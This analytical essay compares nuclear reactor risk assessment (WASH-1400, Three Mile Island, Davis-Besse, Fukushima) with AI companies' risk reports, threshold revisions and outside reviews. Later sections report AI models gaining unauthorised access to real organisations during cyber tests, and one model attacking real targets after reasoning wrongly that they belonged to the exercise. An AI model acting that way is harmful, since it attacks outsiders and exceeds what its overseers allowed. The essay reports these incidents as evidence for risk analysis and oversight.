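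It supported the request with a risk calculation. The analysts assumed the worst outcome was a medium-sized leak, which the emergency cooling system could handle. Reactor water contains boric acid, which can corrode the head's steel if it leaks out, but they dismissed this possibility without giving it a probability. Fleming traces their reasoning to engineering evaluations dating back to the 1980s. Engineers had assumed that leaking water would flash to steam and leave dry crystals, which corrode steel very slowly, and that inspectors would see any damage in time. However, a thick layer of crystals could hide the surface, and inspectors could look at it only when the reactor was cold and depressurised.

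The NRC's staff allowed about half of the delay, and the plant shut down in mid-February. In March, workers repairing a nozzle found that acid had eaten a hole more than six inches deep through the steel of the head. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was left, and it wasn't designed to hold the reactor's pressure by itself. The head had been corroding for at least four years.

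Fleming argues that the risk calculation played only a minor part in this failure. The calculation adopted an assumption that traditional safety engineering had already accepted, and in effect treated a doubtful judgement as 100 percent certain. French regulators trusted the same models less and required more thorough inspections at every refuelling. The cost of these inspections eventually led to the replacement of the heads on the whole French fleet. Fleming also thinks a corrected calculation would probably still have shown only a small, though highly uncertain, risk from waiting a few more months.

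That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because almost any risk looks small over a short delay. Analysts multiply the yearly risk by the fraction of a year that the delay lasts. If a fault adds 20 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage, a three-month delay adds only 5 in a million, and the owner could make the same case for the next three months. The fault at Davis-Besse was also getting worse, and nobody knew how long the lining would last.

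Other investigators blamed the decision more than the model. GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, but still above the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC's inspector general had found in 2002 that the agency allowed the delay in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. If so, the staff went ahead despite their own estimate, and a better one might not have changed their minds.

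The guide's other conditions should have helped, since the vessel is one of the barriers between the fuel and the public, and the plant's licence allowed no leakage through it. But nobody could tell whether the nozzles were leaking without the inspection that FirstEnergy wanted to postpone.

### Which decisions the AI reports feed

Anthropic's risk reports inform decisions about whether to release a model, whether and how to use it inside the company, and which safeguards to apply. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do as a result. No particular rating blocks a release. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust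 must also approve the report.

The company may already have made the decision by the time the report comes out. Reports are not tied to releases, though Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish that analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. The next full report must discuss whether earlier decisions about internal use still look reasonable. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, by contrast, a reactor owner has to persuade the NRC before making a change. OpenAI's new reviews are closer to this timing because they take place before a model moves to staff use or release, although OpenAI reviews itself.

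Anthropic's closest equivalent to the NRC's numerical limits is a set of capability thresholds, similar in kind to those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) changed what follows when a model crosses one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now separates the measures it will take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry, some of which the old policy presented as Anthropic's own commitments.

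For models that could help create novel biological weapons, for example, Anthropic commits to extending its existing level of protection to a wider range of uses. It recommends a more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more dangerous by using or stealing the model.

Anthropic justifies the split as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. *Responsible scaling policy v3*, a post about the change written in a personal capacity, expects some people to be upset at the move away from hard commitments, but points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise them.

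### How Anthropic reworded its thresholds in 2026

Anthropic then changed the thresholds themselves three times in just over three months.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Automated research: "doubling" means the pace of overall AI progress, not the productivity of researchers | Readers had pointed out that the wording was ambiguous |
| 26 May | Novel weapons: the model must "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, where the earlier wording was "significantly help" | To follow the threat of concern more closely |
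| 8 July | Automated research: a steady or slowing pace of progress does not count, even if AI is making it much faster than it would otherwise be | The threshold is for progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating |

A model can now cross the research threshold in two ways. It could be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or AI progress could reach double the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to research, with automation plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81.

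The July change matters if progress is slowing for other reasons. If progress would have fallen to half of last year's pace without AI, and AI has brought it back to last year's pace, then AI has doubled what the pace would have been, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that the slowdown might continue to offset the gains from AI and keep the trend level. That is plausible, but it depends on the other causes continuing to slow progress.

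Two of Anthropic's obligations depend on this wording. Once a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that has significant redactions. If the company also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, it would have to make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, and delay development if necessary until it could. The August report describes the situation on 15 July, one week after the July wording took effect.

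The May change had a more visible effect. According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may give significant help to people trying to make novel weapons but do not meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the old threshold. The new wording is stricter in one respect, because it covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, while the February version concerned far greater damage.

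thezvi found the new research threshold harder to parse but acceptable. He was more worried about the weapons threshold, because a model might make an attack more likely without replacing a rare expert. His broader objection is that the original point of these policies was to agree in advance what a company would do if a model reached a certain level. He now expects companies to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. He accepts that rules nobody can relax would have to be weak from the start. But he wants a much higher bar for relaxing them, especially when a model is about to cross one, and thinks companies should sometimes bear the cost of a threshold they have come to consider mistaken.

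The NRC has revised Regulatory Guide 1.174 several times since 1998 without changing its limits on core damage frequency. Its task was easier because core damage has meant much the same thing for decades, while Anthropic is trying to define abilities that no model has had before. Anthropic (2026) keeps past versions of its policy online with notes on what changed, and it published marked-up copies of the April and May revisions, so readers can at least see what it altered. There is still a problem, because Anthropic is revising thresholds that its own models might cross.

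### A threshold at a factor of two

By the autumn of 2026, outsiders doubted whether Anthropic was still below its research threshold. The public version of its August report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

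METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, since a warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold. She based this on the assessment's public findings and the wording of Anthropic's policy. She also quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, which told investors that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

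Readers cannot settle the question themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

When a central estimate is almost exactly at the limit, it matters very little which side it falls on. If an estimate of 1.97 could easily be wrong by a tenth, the true value is nearly as likely to be 2.1 as 1.9. The NRC's guide addresses this by requiring more scrutiny as a request approaches a limit. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only once the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic can ask for a review earlier, and it gave METR access without being required to. The company suggests that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding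 safeguards may be sensible.

### Numerical limits and who should set them

A capability threshold does not specify how much risk is acceptable. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed setting limits on the risk itself. A company would state, for example, that its model must not raise the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They thought such limits were better founded than capability thresholds but much harder to check. They recommended that, for now, companies set numerical risk limits, use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

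The NRC turned its safety goals into a benchmark for core damage, and it could calculate roughly how many core melts would lead to deaths. To do the same, an AI company would need a similar link between, say, a model's score on a biology test and the yearly chance of an attack. Without one, a numerical limit would mostly show how much risk the company was willing to accept, which would still be useful because outsiders could object to it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places the choice of such criteria in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone analyses the risk.

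Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to AI companies making this choice at all. Their main concern is military AI, but the argument is general. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should only measure the risk, and the public's representatives should weigh it against the benefits. He suggested that a nuclear plant should never expose anyone to a risk of death above about one in 10,000 a year, roughly the level people accept in ordinary life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over both jobs, and cite an arms race with China and speculative threats to human existence to justify looser standards than other dangerous technologies have to meet.

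The reactor record supports the principle better than it supports their account of the history. They say American safety limits came largely from broad democratic deliberation. But AEC staff wrote down their one-in-a-million goal informally in the 1960s, and dozens of large reactors were running before the NRC adopted public goals in 1986. From then on, though, government officials who answered to Congress set the limit, and a company that wanted to run a riskier plant could not change it.

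Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic makes these decisions itself for now because nobody else has the authority. That describes the present situation fairly, but it doesn't address the complaint that the public has had no say in how much risk counts as "low".

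### What the law requires

Laws in Europe, California and New York now oblige large developers to assess catastrophic risk, but none of them sets a maximum.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most powerful general-purpose models. A company can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives it a recognised way to show that it complies. A signatory must define tiers of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It sends its report on the model to the Commission's AI Office but does not have to publish all of it.

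The code also requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model, unless the company can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or has searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. These evaluators examine the model, so the code does not guarantee an outside review of the company's whole argument, of the kind METR has carried out. The Act gave the Commission the power to fine companies from August 2026.

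California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess that risk and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require outside review, so a company can comply by disclosing that it had none. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.

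Two other provisions of SB 53 affect how companies present and revise their estimates. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that makes a material change to its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This publication requirement may not apply to the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with the law.

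New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law. Both require companies to describe the role of outside evaluators but do not require them to hire any. Under the RAISE Act, developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

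## How estimates compare with later experience

Regulators and companies usually have to act on a risk estimate long before anyone can check it. Reactor accidents are so rare that years of safe operation fit almost any plausible estimate. But there have been enough accidents since 1975 to test some of the early estimates, and less serious incidents have already led Anthropic to correct one of its own risk estimates.

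### What an accident-free record can show

When WASH-1400 came out, commercial reactors of the kind it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission called this "significant" in the executive summary. The record ruled out very high accident rates, but it was almost useless for checking the study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

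Suppose core melts happen independently, at an average rate of λ per reactor-year. The chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is then e^(−λT). At 95 percent confidence, the highest rate that a clean record leaves open is the one that would still produce such a record 5 percent of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/T

For 200 reactor-years the limit is 3/200, or 1.5 in 100 per reactor-year. Lowering it to one in 20,000 would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt. That is 600 years for a fleet of 100 reactors, or about 150 years for the roughly 400 now operating worldwide.

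| True rate of core melts per reactor-year | Chance of none in 200 reactor-years | Chance of none in 2,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 14% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 99% | 90% |

Reactors would most likely have had no meltdowns by 1975 whether the true rate was one in 1,000 reactor-years or one in 20,000.

The record was also clean partly because the NRC did not count Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit cooled by liquid sodium, where some of the fuel melted in 1966. The NRC left it out because WASH-1400 covered only water-cooled reactors. That was reasonable, since sodium-cooled reactors fail in different ways, but which reactors to count became much more contentious after later accidents.

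For AI models the limit is far looser, because companies replace them so quickly. If a model has been in public use for three months without causing a catastrophe, the same formula gives an upper limit of 12 catastrophes a year. METR still gave some weight to weeks of public use without a major incident when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. This was sensible, because major incidents should be much more common than catastrophes, so their absence is more informative.

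### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at unit 2 of Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure but stuck open. A light in the control room misled the operators, because it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the flow. Water escaped for more than two hours before someone shut a second valve in the same line, and about half of the core melted. The containment held, and people nearby received only small doses of radiation.

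WASH-1400 had anticipated much of the Three Mile Island accident. According to the NRC's web history, the study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to meltdown risk. It had also estimated that most core melts would cause no early deaths, and the one at Three Mile Island caused none.

The study team had mostly considered operators who forgot a step or did it wrongly, for instance by leaving a valve shut after maintenance. It had not anticipated that operators might misunderstand what was happening and deliberately turn down a safeguard that was working, as they did at Three Mile Island. Such a mistake can defeat several backups at once, because the operators base every decision on the same wrong assumption. The reactor also differed from the one the team had analysed, which was at a Westinghouse plant. Babcock & Wilcox had designed the Three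 Mile Island reactor with less water in its steam generators, so a fault in them affected the reactor faster.

There had also been a direct warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged the company to alert other plants, but it had not done so before the accident.

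A presidential commission under John Kemeny found that, on WASH-1400's figures, the country should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island in its first 400 or so reactor-years. That makes sense for the stuck valve, since valves had stuck several times before, but not for the melted core. WASH-1400 estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, which gives about a 2 percent chance of at least one in 400.

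The less certain people were beforehand, the more the accident should have changed their estimate. Under Bayes' rule, they should reweight each possible melt rate by how likely that rate was to produce exactly one melt in 400 reactor-years. Someone who trusted WASH-1400's narrow range, with a median of 5 in 100,000 and an error factor of 5, would end up with a median of about 12 in 100,000. Someone who accepted Lewis's criticism of that range, and so kept the median but used an error factor of 30, would end up with about 60 in 100,000, or one in 1,600.

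The accident also revived support for PRA. Tom Murley recalled that the NRC's decision on the Lewis report "had a chilling effect on the staff", but official inquiries into Three Mile Island called for more risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, considered PRA important for licensing reviews, new designs and setting priorities for research and inspection.

PRA recovered mainly because the alternative, in which regulators concentrated on a fixed list of accidents, especially the sudden break of a large pipe, had done worse. WASH-1400 had ranked small leaks and human error as greater risks than large breaks, and this ranking was useful even to people who distrusted its estimate of total risk. The NRC's historian adds that nobody expected PRA to prove reactors the safest technology anymore, so engineers could concentrate on using it to make them safer.

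### The 1982 precursor study

A precursor is a real event that completes part of a path to a severe accident, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did. Precursors are much more common than core melts, so analysts can use them to test an estimate without waiting for a melt. In 1982 the NRC published a study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory of all the precursors the lab could find at American reactors between 1969 and 1979.

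The analysts started with the reports that reactor owners must file when equipment fails or something else goes wrong. According to Lochbaum, they screened 19,400 reports, examined 529 in detail, identified 169 precursors and judged 52 of them significant. For each significant event, they used an event tree to calculate the chance that everything else needed for core damage would have failed too, treating whatever had failed as certain to fail.

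Suppose an emergency pump is broken for six months before anyone notices. If small pipe breaks happen once in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of one during those months is 1 in 2,000. With the pump broken, only the backup could prevent core damage, and it fails one time in 50, so the chance of core damage is 1 in 100,000. Adding up these chances for all such events and dividing by the total reactor-years of operation gives a core damage frequency that depends partly on what actually happened.

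The result was between 1.7 and 4.5 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or 34 to 90 times the estimate in WASH-1400. At that rate, a fleet of 70 reactors would average one every three to eight years.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island, reanalysed the same events. Its estimates for the ten most serious were far lower than the NRC's, except for Three Mile Island. According to Lochbaum, the closest match among the others was a 1974 loss of outside power at Haddam Neck in Connecticut, where the institute's estimate was less than 7 percent of the NRC's. For the Browns Ferry fire, it was less than 1 percent.

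Even when analysts knew everything that had broken, they still had to judge how likely the operators were to save the core with the equipment that still worked. That is hard to settle afterwards, because a successful rescue may have been skilful or lucky. Lochbaum quotes a 1975 memo in which Stephen Hanauer, by then an NRC adviser, wrote that "you can make probabilistic numbers prove anything". Lochbaum thinks the gap between the two sets of estimates proved Hanauer right.

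Later experience supports the industry's side more than Lochbaum allows. American reactors have run for more than 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. Even the low end of the 1982 range implies seven or eight melts over that time, with about a 1 in 2,000 chance of none. The NRC's figure was therefore much too high for reactors in later decades. It may still have been about right for the 1970s, because owners changed their equipment, procedures and training after the accident.

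The 4,500 reactor-years without a melt since 1979 do not confirm the industry's estimates either. By the 3/T formula, they only set an upper limit of one melt per 1,500 reactor-years.

The NRC still analyses precursors, and it put the chance of core damage from the corroded vessel head at Davis-Besse at about 6 in 1,000. The method's main weakness is that it still depends on event trees, so it leaves out any accident path missing from the trees until some event reveals it.

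### Fukushima and the worldwide record

The tsunami that struck Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011 was about 14 metres high at the site. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had prepared it for a wave of less than 6 metres. In 2008 the company's staff had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but managers did not act on the result. The company's risk assessments concentrated on faults that begin inside the plant, so its calculated core damage frequencies did not account for tsunamis. Analysts also usually assessed reactors one at a time, but the wave disabled cooling at three reactors at once.

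By then the world's power reactors had run for about 14,400 reactor-years. WASH-1400's rate implies 0.7 core melts in that time. How far this is from the actual number depends on how one counts Fukushima.

| What to count | Number by March 2011 | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 2,900 reactor-years | 1 in 1,100 |
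| Separate accidents | 3 | 1 in 4,800 reactor-years | 1 in 27 |

The second row is the fairer test, because the formula assumes independent events and one wave caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. If the WASH-1400 estimate were right, this result would have had a 1 in 27 chance, which is evidence against the estimate but doesn't refute it. However, many owners and designers had claimed much lower frequencies than WASH-1400. At a frequency of one in 100,000, the chance of three accidents would have been about 1 in 2,300.

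Several critics have compared PRA estimates with the accident record. M. V. Ramana, a physicist who studies nuclear policy, argued in *Beyond Our Imagination* (2011) that severe accidents would be far more frequent than PRAs predicted. In *How Safe Is Nuclear Power?* (2016), Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting estimated one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years, which implied an almost 70 percent chance of another somewhere within ten years. Suvrat Raju's *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) used Bayesian methods and concluded that the record ruled out the industry's figures with very high confidence, under any reasonable assumption about how safety standards varied over time and between regions.

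Defenders of PRA reply that a worldwide average mixes very different plants. The Chernobyl reactor had an unstable design and no Western-style containment, and no American PRA covered it. This is a good reason to leave Chernobyl out of a test of WASH-1400. Fukushima is harder to leave out because its reactors were General Electric designs similar to many in the United States. Before 2011, few people would have said that the industry's estimates did not apply to reactors of this type.

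Defenders also say that reactors have become safer. Rose and Sweeting looked for signs that the industry had learned from accidents and found little or none, depending on which list of accidents they used. With so few accidents, though, their test could easily miss a real improvement. There were two core-melt accidents in roughly the first 5,500 reactor-years, up to 1990, and one in the next 9,000. The observed rate fell by a factor of about three, but even if the underlying rate had stayed constant, chance would produce a drop at least this large about one time in three.

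No power reactor has melted down since Fukushima. Rose and Sweeting estimated about a 30 percent chance of a decade without a meltdown, so this record is weak evidence against their estimate. The additional years without a meltdown also lower the worldwide average to about one accident in 7,000 reactor-years.

John Downer, a sociologist, studied how experts and officials defended reactor risk assessment after the accident. In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) he identified four arguments:

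- The assessment did not fail, because it had never promised that such an accident would not happen.
- It failed, but that tells us nothing about assessments of other reactors.
- The calculation was sound, but the people running the plant did not follow the rules.
- The calculation was flawed, and engineers have since corrected the flaw.

Any of these arguments can be true in a given case. Downer worried that together they can keep almost any accident from discrediting the method. If defenders can always call a failed estimate irrelevant or say they have fixed it, experience can never lower anyone's confidence in the next estimate. The fairest way to use such an argument is to state which plants and hazards an estimate covers before anything goes wrong.

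### The gap in Anthropic's filters

Nobody is known to have caused a catastrophe with an AI model, and no model is known to have caused one by itself, so Anthropic's ratings have not been tested by an accident like Three Mile Island or Fukushima. The ratings have been tested by several incidents that resemble precursors to a catastrophe.

Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons were off for contractors' chats for about eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to these unfiltered chats. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers. The system also excluded these chats from review, so Anthropic could not have noticed misuse without going back to the raw transcripts.

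In February, while the gap was open, Anthropic had described who could use its more capable models without the filters. It mentioned up to 10,000 exemptions at a life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred other people, but not the contractors. It also described regular tests that sent the same prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms to check that the filters worked equally well on all of them, but none of this revealed the gap.

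In a footnote, Anthropic had treated filter outages as somewhat worse than periods when a highly effective workaround was publicly known, and had expected outages to be rare. Its earlier analysis had expected a public workaround to be available on no more than one day in five to ten, but for the contractors the filters were down every day.

The February report had therefore assumed, probably unintentionally, that this problem would not occur. Anthropic wrote in August that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report was incomplete in the same way as the Zion and Indian Point studies, which omitted the broken cooling-water pipe. The estimate that outages would be rare may have been correct for the customers Anthropic had in mind.

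Anthropic then looked for harm by having a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmless or harmful uses.

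This is another clean record, and the same statistics apply to it. If the search would have caught every case, finding no misuse among 50,000 people means with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 17,000 similar people would misuse such access. The sample of 30 is weaker evidence. If staff drew it from the 378 flagged transcripts and found nothing harmful, as many as 34 of the 378 could still have been harmful. The exercises deserved a closer look because Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have been hired for that kind of work.

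Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It nevertheless raised its February rating for biological weapons from "very low" to "low". A precursor calculation with invented numbers shows how both judgments could be reasonable. If one person in a million would try to start a pandemic with a model's help, a group of 50,000 people has about a 5 percent chance of including such a person. If that person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the gap would have added 5 in 100,000 to the chance of a catastrophe. Almost certainly nothing would happen, but a company that had put the risk at one in a million would have underestimated it at least 50-fold.

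Correcting the old rating also counts in Anthropic's favour. It wrote that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely, when it could have used the last of Downer's arguments and said only that it had found and fixed a flaw. thezvi also took the revision as a sign that there may be further errors. The Indian Point analysts had drawn the opposite conclusion about accidents missing from their list.

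A second failure on the same platforms supports that view. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors were using its models outside their assigned work. An outsider reported this to the company, whose own monitoring had again missed the problem. For about two weeks, the contractors had been able to use Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the report. The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

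### Evaluations with live internet access

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its cybersecurity tests were less isolated than it had thought. It had begun looking two days after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the tests' supplier.

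The earliest incidents dated from April, so nobody had noticed them for about three months. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed. This weakens the argument from public use that METR relied on in its reviews, because the absence of reported incidents is less reassuring if organisations do not detect such intrusions.

Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed is about one in 23,500, but a useful accident rate would divide the six by only the runs in which the connection was live and the model had some reason to use it. There were probably far fewer of those.

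The number of known incidents also grew as Anthropic looked harder. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the company had now found four affected evaluations, all from the same supplier. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added further cases in October, some of them on US government websites. Anthropic considered the new cases much less severe and said they had minimal real-world impact. Much of the increase came from better searching, so a rising monthly count would not necessarily mean that its models were getting worse. The NRC's analysts could count precursors more consistently because owners had to report faults under the same rules each year.

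It is less clear here than with the filters whether an earlier report had assumed that such incidents would not happen. They happened after February, so they do not show that the February rating was wrong when Anthropic published it. But they would not have fit easily into that report, which defined sabotage as a model tampering with the organisation using it in a way that makes a future catastrophe more likely. In these incidents, the models attacked outsiders while trying to complete an assigned exercise. Neither the February report nor the August report treated cyberattacks as a separate threat model, and thezvi found the omission odd. He also notes that the August report does allow for misconfigured test environments.

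Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It saw no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own, and said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the models' actions. This resembles Downer's third argument, that the people in charge did not follow the rules. Anthropic's explanation is a fair account of the models' part in the incidents, but a weaker defence of the risk rating, because the rating also depends on the company's safeguards, which include keeping tests sealed off.

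Claude Opus 4.7 continued after identifying that it had reached a real system. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet but concluded that it was not. A newer research model stopped when it identified its target as real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic thought these differences were consistent with improvement in newer models, but warned that three uncontrolled incidents could not establish it.

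### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Five days after Anthropic published that account, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident of its own. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off some of their safeguards to see what they could do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour.

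AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 to Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs, a rate of 21 percent. All the other models together accounted for one in 79 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted but called the incident serious.

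Unlike the chance of a catastrophe, a rate of nine in 43 is high enough to measure, though a sample this small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 35 percent. The larger uncertainty is which situations the rate applies to, because it comes from a single challenge that asked for an attack, with Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyber misuse turned off. A precursor analyst would multiply the rate by the chance that those safeguards fail and by the chance that a real task gives the model a similar reason to attack, but neither chance is known.

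To find out why the model had behaved this way, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people when the researchers asked it directly. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

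It is harder to explain these results as a misunderstanding than those of Anthropic's own tests, where the models had received false information about their surroundings. Here, Mythos 5 gave bad reasons of its own for ignoring possible harm.

The February report made no claim about Mythos 5, which had not yet been released. The August report covered it and came out ten days after AISI's disclosure. It rated the expected harm from known misalignment as "low", although Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts. A full review might support that rating, since nobody was hurt and the outcome was far from a catastrophe, but Anthropic had left out the most relevant new evidence.

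According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since widened monitoring of its internal AI agents and asked every outside organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. AISI no longer gives models open internet access by default in its cyber tests.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to believe it was in a simulation. The electricity industry faced a similar choice with accident precursors, and usually assumed that the remaining safeguards would have held. If an AI company discounted every incident in which a model believed it was being tested, it would discard much of its evidence, because it looks for dangerous behaviour by running tests.

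## How far reactor methods can carry over to AI

Several groups outside the AI companies have begun to calculate AI risk much as engineers calculate reactor risk. Other researchers think AI and reactors are too different for the method to transfer, and supporters of the method accept some of their reasons.

### The case for calculating

SaferAI, a research group that studies AI risk management, treats WASH-1400 as a precedent for its own risk estimates. The NRC soon withdrew its support for the study's overall risk estimate, but the study was still useful. Critics could challenge its written assumptions one by one, and its calculations had drawn attention to small leaks and human error before the Three Mile Island accident. SaferAI expects its first figures to be flawed too, and hopes they will be useful in the same way.

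Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They object to capability thresholds because a company that measures what its AI can do, but not the resulting risk, cannot tell how much a safeguard reduces that risk or whether the reduction is enough. With published numbers, experts could also see exactly where they disagree.

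Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, want AI companies to publish such numbers themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the piece as the authors' own opinion. They reviewed the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in early 2025, and found that none provided for estimating probabilities. They want each company to estimate the chance that it would fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, detect one, or provide adequate safeguards, and then to estimate the remaining risk.

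One of their examples is Anthropic's decision to leave highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues would have accepted the omission if Anthropic had given good evidence that the risk was below some percentage, but they do not accept ignorance as a reason. Lewis's group made a similar exception for bounds in 1978. Collman and colleagues also predict that an honest estimate of total risk would look unacceptable, but a reader who expects it to look acceptable has just as much reason to want the estimate.

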